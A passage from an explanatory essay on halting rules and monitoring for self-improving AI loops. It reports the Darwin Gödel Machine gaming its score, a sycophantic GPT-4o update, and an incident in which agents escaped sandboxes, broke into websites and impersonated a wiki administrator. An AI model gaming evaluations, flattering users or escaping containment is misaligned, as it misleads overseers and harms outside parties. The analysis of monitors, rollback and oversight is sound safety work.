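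A rule that halted any run with implausibly good results would have correctly stopped the aircraft run, but it would also have stopped the multiplexer run, whose results were valid. The researchers could tell the two apart only by checking the solutions against the task itself. This was easy for the multiplexer because an 11-input version, for example, has only 2,048 possible cases. The aircraft simulation had no such complete test. An automatic check for impossible forces would have caught the overflow, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

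A check designed for a known problem can still fail if the system evolves while the check is in place. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates without also getting faster at copying themselves. His program measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

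The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, which only partly solved the problem. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria solved this by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

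Ofria noticed the problem because he also measured copying speed outside the test. An operator who looked only at the results would have thought the test was working. Self-editing agents can also defeat the measures used to evaluate them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, once raised a score without doing the task.

### High accuracy with no cases found

A score can also look good because it mostly measures the easy part of the task. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied a loop called Pythia at Massachusetts General Hospital. Pythia's language model looks for a symptom in doctors' notes, explains its mistakes and rewrites its own prompt. They ran the loop for seven rounds on each of three symptoms, with 200 notes for development and another 200 for validation.

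The loop tracks sensitivity, the share of real cases found, and specificity, the share of other notes correctly ruled out. In each round it tries to improve whichever is below its target, starting with sensitivity if both are. For brain fog, a symptom of long COVID, this made the prompt's sensitivity on the validation notes swing between 0 and 100 per cent. Changes that reduced false alarms made the prompt miss real cases, and attempts to recover those cases destabilised it again.

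In rounds 3 and 6, the prompt found no cases of brain fog, yet its accuracy was between 95 and 97 per cent. Only six of the 200 validation notes described brain fog, so answering "no" for every note would have been 97 per cent accurate.

The F1 score reveals this failure because it ignores correct negative answers. It is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. A prompt that finds nothing scores zero. These are the F1 scores on the validation notes:

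| Symptom | Share of notes | Round 1 | Round 7 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

Cagan and colleagues conclude that the decline was worse for rarer symptoms. Brain fog fits this pattern, but shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its score fell more than chest pain's. Shortness of breath also had its best score in round 6, just before its final drop, so a good score in one round was weak evidence that the next would be good.

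The loop already had an automatic safeguard. If the F1 score on the development notes fell between rounds, the loop returned to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid. The safeguard did not prevent the swings, and the researchers then tried two more remedies.

One remedy was a guiding agent, which interrupted the loop when results failed to improve and told it to try another direction. This reduced the swings on the development notes but made the prompts fit those notes too closely. For brain fog, the best F1 score was 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the validation ones, so an operator who saw only the development score would have thought the remedy was working.

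The other was a selector agent, which waited for all seven rounds to finish, then returned the prompt with the best F1 score on the development notes. It chose round 1 for all three symptoms, which avoided the losses of the later rounds but missed the better brain fog prompt from round 2. Stopping after round 1 would have produced the same prompts with a fraction of the computation.

With six cases, though, these differences may reflect only a few notes. A prompt that finds one case and raises one false alarm has an F1 score of 0.25, and one that finds two with one false alarm scores 0.44, so the gap between rounds 1 and 2 could be due to a single note. The selector's prompt for brain fog scored 331 per cent higher than a list of search terms chosen by experts, but that list had flagged every note.

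The researchers saw the collapse because they measured sensitivity after every round. An alarm for any prompt that found no cases would have caught it in round 3. With only six cases, the alarm would also flag some working prompts, since a prompt that finds 30 per cent of cases on average would miss all six about 12 per cent of the time. More labelled cases would make the alarm more reliable.

The labels may also be wrong. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) describes an earlier study that used the same kind of loop to find signs of cognitive decline. Sensitivity fell from 91 per cent on balanced data to 62 per cent when the condition was as rare as it is in practice. Independent experts then reviewed the supposed misses on which the system and the original reviewers disagreed, and judged the system's reasoning clinically appropriate in 44 per cent.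 A rule that halted the system for missing too many cases would have counted these as misses.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. People chose the changes and decided to release them, without an automatic loop, but they made the same kind of decision that an acceptance gate automates. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), which attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

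OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to the use of memory and newer data. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed such a combined effect.

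Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) that could have confirmed their concern, and it decided to trust the favourable results.

The user trial was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to attract. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update. A sequential test like Netflix's would have had the same problem if it had used these ratings.

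The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and about five to withdraw the update fully. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the withdrawal followed widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas.

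An automatic test for sycophancy would probably have caught this before the release. People had anticipated this problem, unlike the overflow in Feldt's simulator. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. After the withdrawal, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over testers' concerns, even when the measurements look good.

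### The halts that nobody can check

OpenAI's new policy would have stopped the April update, but we don't know how often it would stop a good one. Suppose testers have vague concerns about 20 of 100 updates, and two of those 20 are harmful. Blocking all 20 would prevent two failures but also block 18 harmless updates. We can't estimate the real numbers because the accounts of the April update don't include how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well.

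If OpenAI had withheld a good update, no failure would have been visible, and its staff might have believed they had prevented one. A correct halt can be just as hard to recognise as a mistaken one. Yin and colleagues know that their stopping rule avoided the "answer A" instruction only because they also ran the loop to the end.

The closest thing to a report of a false halt is a project that Carole Knibbe nearly abandoned as a doctoral student. Knibbe was using a simulation called Aevol to study how gene order evolves, but none of the promising early results held up, and the project seemed likely to fail. The only clear pattern was that genome size depended on the mutation rate, which Knibbe considered trivial. The bioinformatician Laurent Duret pointed out in a chance corridor conversation that no existing model had predicted this for the non-coding part of the genome. The finding led to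 a new mathematical model of genome evolution. A stopping rule based on the original question would have ended the project before that conversation.

Lenat's work went through a similar period. Johnson reports that AM, Eurisko's predecessor, discovered mathematical concepts, but the share of good ones fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent after the first 200 discoveries. Adding heuristics helped only slightly, so halting AM at that point would have lost little. Lenat then tried letting heuristics modify one another, and the results were repeatedly terrible. They improved as he broke the heuristics' code into smaller pieces, from about 60 lines each to three. Ending the research during the bad years would have been a false halt, although ending many of the individual runs would not have been.

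People seldom publish the history of a project that never succeeded, so these recoveries are not evidence that a struggling project usually succeeds. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose their 32 from 90 submissions. They also point out that researchers usually publish their successful final experiments and leave out the earlier failures. Their collection includes both Feldt's exploit and Hodjat's valid solution, but because of this selection we can't use it to estimate how common each kind is.

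The people who report a case are often responsible for the system, and details can change in the retelling. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which summarizes the clinical study for general readers, the guiding agent made the swings worse. In the study itself, the agent reduced the swings on the development notes but made the prompts less reliable on new ones. An operator who read only the summary might expect a failing remedy to produce larger swings.

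## What a false halt and a missed failure cost

An operator deciding whether to halt a run has to weigh the harm from a false halt against the harm from a missed failure, as well as considering the detector's error rates. A 5 per cent chance that something has gone wrong may justify halting an agent that can make payments, but it would hardly matter for one that edits a prompt on a test server.

### The halting threshold

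Let q be the probability that a run is pathological, given everything the operator knows. Let F be the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed failure, each measured against the right decision. Halting is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so it costs (1 − q)F on average. Continuing is a mistake with probability q and costs qM on average. Halting is therefore cheaper when qM > (1 − q)F, which rearranges to

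q > F/(F + M).

If a false halt and a missed failure are equally bad, the operator should halt when the run is more likely than not to be pathological. The rule depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so an operator who can't put a number on the harm from either can still use it by judging that one is, say, 20 times as bad as the other.

Suppose 1 per cent of all rounds are pathological, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the good rounds. In 10,000 rounds, it flags 95 of the 100 pathological rounds and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are real.

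If M is 20 times F, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, and the operator should halt. Halting at 100 such alarms costs about 84F in false halts, while ignoring them costs about 320F in missed failures. If being able to restore an earlier version cuts M to 3 times F, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Halting at 100 alarms still costs about 84F, but ignoring them costs about 48F, so the operator should not halt.

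The base rate (the share of all rounds that are pathological) matters as much as M and F. If M is 3F, an alarm from this detector justifies halting when the base rate is above 1.7 per cent, but hardly any operator knows the base rate that precisely.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a detector. The general monitor that Cao and colleagues tested on Seaquest missed 5 per cent of failures but raised alarms on 69 per cent of harmless changes. They also asked agents to write a monitor after finishing their programs, and these monitors missed 25 per cent of failures but raised alarms on only 8 per cent of harmless changes. If half of all changes are harmful, the general monitor is the better choice when a missed failure is more than about three times as bad as a needless alarm. If one change in ten is harmful, a missed failure has to be more than about 27 times as bad. The comparison is approximate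 because the two sets of programs differed somewhat.

### Measured costs

False halts lost points on both benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues studied. Stopping early lost about 4.8 and 7.2 points, and giving a working run's remaining time to a fresh attempt lost 5.8 and 5.1. A strict acceptance gate causes the same kind of error on a smaller scale, and one such gate rejected a real improvement of 7.5 points in 92 per cent of its decisions.

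A missed failure can waste computation, as when the SearchQA loop used almost 24 million tokens after its gains had levelled off. It can also damage a working program, which can be worse. The failing Seaquest programs in Cao and colleagues' work had dropped to 5 per cent of their original performance, and the agents' repairs brought them back up to 81 per cent.

These costs change during a run. If the only danger is stagnation, M is C, the price of the remaining rounds. Let V be the value of the gain that a productive run would still make. Halting that run loses V but saves C, so F is V − C and the threshold is 1 − C/V. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run of 80 iterations cost about $22,000. If the run could still make a gain worth $30,000, the threshold would be 63 per cent at iteration 40 and 91 per cent at iteration 70. An operator who has paid for most of a run should therefore be fairly sure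 that it is stagnant before halting it. If the run has lost a safeguard, however, the harm can keep growing for as long as people use the system.

### Actions between halting and continuing

Pausing for a second test that is as accurate as the first, with independent errors, changes q, the probability of pathology. A second alarm raises it from 16 to 78 per cent, and a pass lowers it to 1 per cent. If M is 3F, halting only after two alarms costs about 7F per 100 first alarms, compared with 48F for ignoring them all. A second test is therefore worth running if its cost, including the delay, is less than about 0.4F. The benefit is smaller if the two tests share questions or biases, because their errors are then not independent.

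Rolling back to an earlier version lowers M, because it limits the damage to the period before the operator notices. Keeping an archive of halted branches lowers F, because if a halted branch turns out to be sound, the operator can resume it and has lost only time. Rollback and archiving therefore move the threshold in opposite directions.

Another option is to continue the suspect branch in isolation, without access to users, outside systems or shared memory, while an older version does the real work. A missed failure then costs little more than computing time. The table shows how these measures could change the decision after an alarm, with illustrative costs in units of the original F:

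| Precautions | F | M | Threshold | Decision at 16 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 5% | Halt |
| Rollback | 1 | 3 | 25% | Continue |
| Rollback, and an archive of halted branches | 0.25 | 3 | 8% | Halt |
| Isolation of the suspect branch | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | Continue in isolation |

Isolation also provides evidence about false halts that operating records lack. An operator could let a random sample of the runs that the rule would halt continue in isolation. If 6 of 50 recovered, the estimated rate of false halts would be 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 24. The sample has to be random because an operator who continued only the promising runs would overestimate the rate.

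### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an old version does not undo what the newer one did to the outside world. Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which AI agents got out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one of them, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Some of their edits came from an account whose name imitated an administrator's by swapping one Latin letter for a Cyrillic one. The wiki's owners can reverse the edits, but nobody can undo a break-in or make people forget a false message. The incidents also show that isolation lowers M only if the agents can't get out of the sandbox.

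Even a small chance of permanent harm can outweigh the benefit of rollback. Suppose rollback has cut M to 3F, but one missed failure in 1,000 causes outside harm of 20,000F. This adds an average of 20F to M, bringing it to 23F, and the threshold falls back to about 4 per cent.

Contaminated data can also survive a rollback. A faulty version may have written to a memory that other agents read, or produced text that has since gone into training data. The restored version may then learn the fault again, much as the agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* went wrong after reading a weaker agent's record. Operators can reduce this risk by labelling all stored data with the version that produced it, so they can remove a faulty version's data when they roll it back.

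Safeguards that disappeared unnoticed are harder to restore, because the operator may go back to the wrong version. Suppose two safeguards each prevent the same harm, and the loop deletes one in round 5 and the other in round 12. The harm first appears in round 12, so the operator restores the version from round 11. That version behaves well but is one deletion away from the same failure. To identify round 4 as the right version, the operator would have to compare the safeguards in each version, since the versions from rounds 4 and 11 would behave the same in tests.

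### How many false halts high stakes justify

When a failure would be catastrophic, the rule supports halting on very weak evidence. If M is more than 99 times F, the threshold is below the example's 1 per cent base rate, so the operator should let a round proceed only after it has passed the test. Of the 9,410 rounds that the detector doesn't flag, 5 are still pathological, or about 0.05 per cent. If M is more than about 1,900 times F, even this risk is above the threshold, and the operator should not run the system at all until they have a better detector or a way to reduce the harm.

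*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a way to decide which of an AI company's computing work counts towards a limit on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield think overlooking work that speeds up AI progress is much worse than a false alarm, which here means counting harmless work by mistake. Even so, they reject the simplest rule, which is to count everything, partly because its false alarms would leave companies no computing power for safety research.

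### Alarm fatigue

The calculation so far assumes that operators keep responding to alarms even when most are false. Hospital intensive care units provide data on what happens in practice. Between 72 and 99 per cent of their alarms are false positives, according to *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient in one nursing shift, of which only 5 to 13 per cent lead to an intervention. Responding to alarms takes 35 per cent of a nurse's working time.

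Many hospital alarms get no useful response. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored, delayed answering or switched off 58 per cent of the recorded alarms without dealing with the cause. After the researchers introduced the manual, the share of effective responses rose from 39 to 47 per cent. A review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cites a study in which 93 per cent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a study of hospitals in Makkah, reports that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disable the alarms.

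An engineer who supervises a few self-improving runs hears far fewer alarms than a nurse, so fatigue may be milder, but the loss of trust could be similar. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that the share of alarms people respond to roughly matches how often they believe the system is right, whether that is 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. If operators behaved this way, they would respond to 16 per cent of the alarms in the example. The detector would flag 95 of every 100 pathological rounds, but operators would act on only about 15.

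An automatic second test would also help. If only confirmed alarms reached a person, there would be about 115 instead of 590, and 78 per cent of them would be real. By the same rule of thumb, operators would act on about 70 of the 100 pathological rounds, even though the two tests together flag slightly fewer of them than one test does. A fully automatic halt works without anyone responding, but a person has to restart the system after each false halt and can usually loosen the rule or switch it off.

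### Proposed limits on recursive self-improvement

AI companies now face a similar decision about their own research. In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that this needs a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

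In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a waiting period in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

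Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such waits would gain. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
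|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay slows progress by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. A halt that is expensive for a company may therefore do little to slow progress. The analyses agree, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same forecasting model.

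These waits apply whether or not anything looks wrong, so they don't depend on detecting pathology. Their value for safety depends on people using the time to run more tests, because a company that ran none would learn nothing from the wait.

Other proposals limit a measured quantity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggests common limits based partly on perplexity (how badly a model predicts text). Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity figures are not directly comparable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the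 later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much better at AI research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. For a later stage, they give the example of independent assessors enforcing a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month. At that limit, the risk would add up to about 11 per cent in a year. If we treat the limit as a halting threshold, it implies that an existential catastrophe is only 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one-month halt. Few people would defend that ratio, so the limit makes more sense as a compromise than as the result of weighing the two harms.

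Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that assessors could apply such a risk limit, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Rules that take effect only when danger is near may also come too late if slowing down takes longer than expected. A limit on resources does not require estimating the risk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend at most 15 per cent of their computing power on making AI more capable, and roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

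Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much harm a false halt (F) and a missed failure (M) would do. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers slowing down much less harmful, since the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a company should stop even if its competitors don't, because the possible loss is human extinction. He calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain only 84 days.

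The halting rule also assumes that halting prevents the failure, which may not be true if a competitor carries on. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the choice as a game in which another party faces the same decision, and argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If halting prevents only a share s of the harm, the threshold becomes F/(F + sM). With M at 20F, a company whose halt would prevent a tenth of the harm has a threshold of 33 per cent instead of 5 per cent. An agreement under which competitors also halt would raise s, and so justify halting on much weaker evidence.
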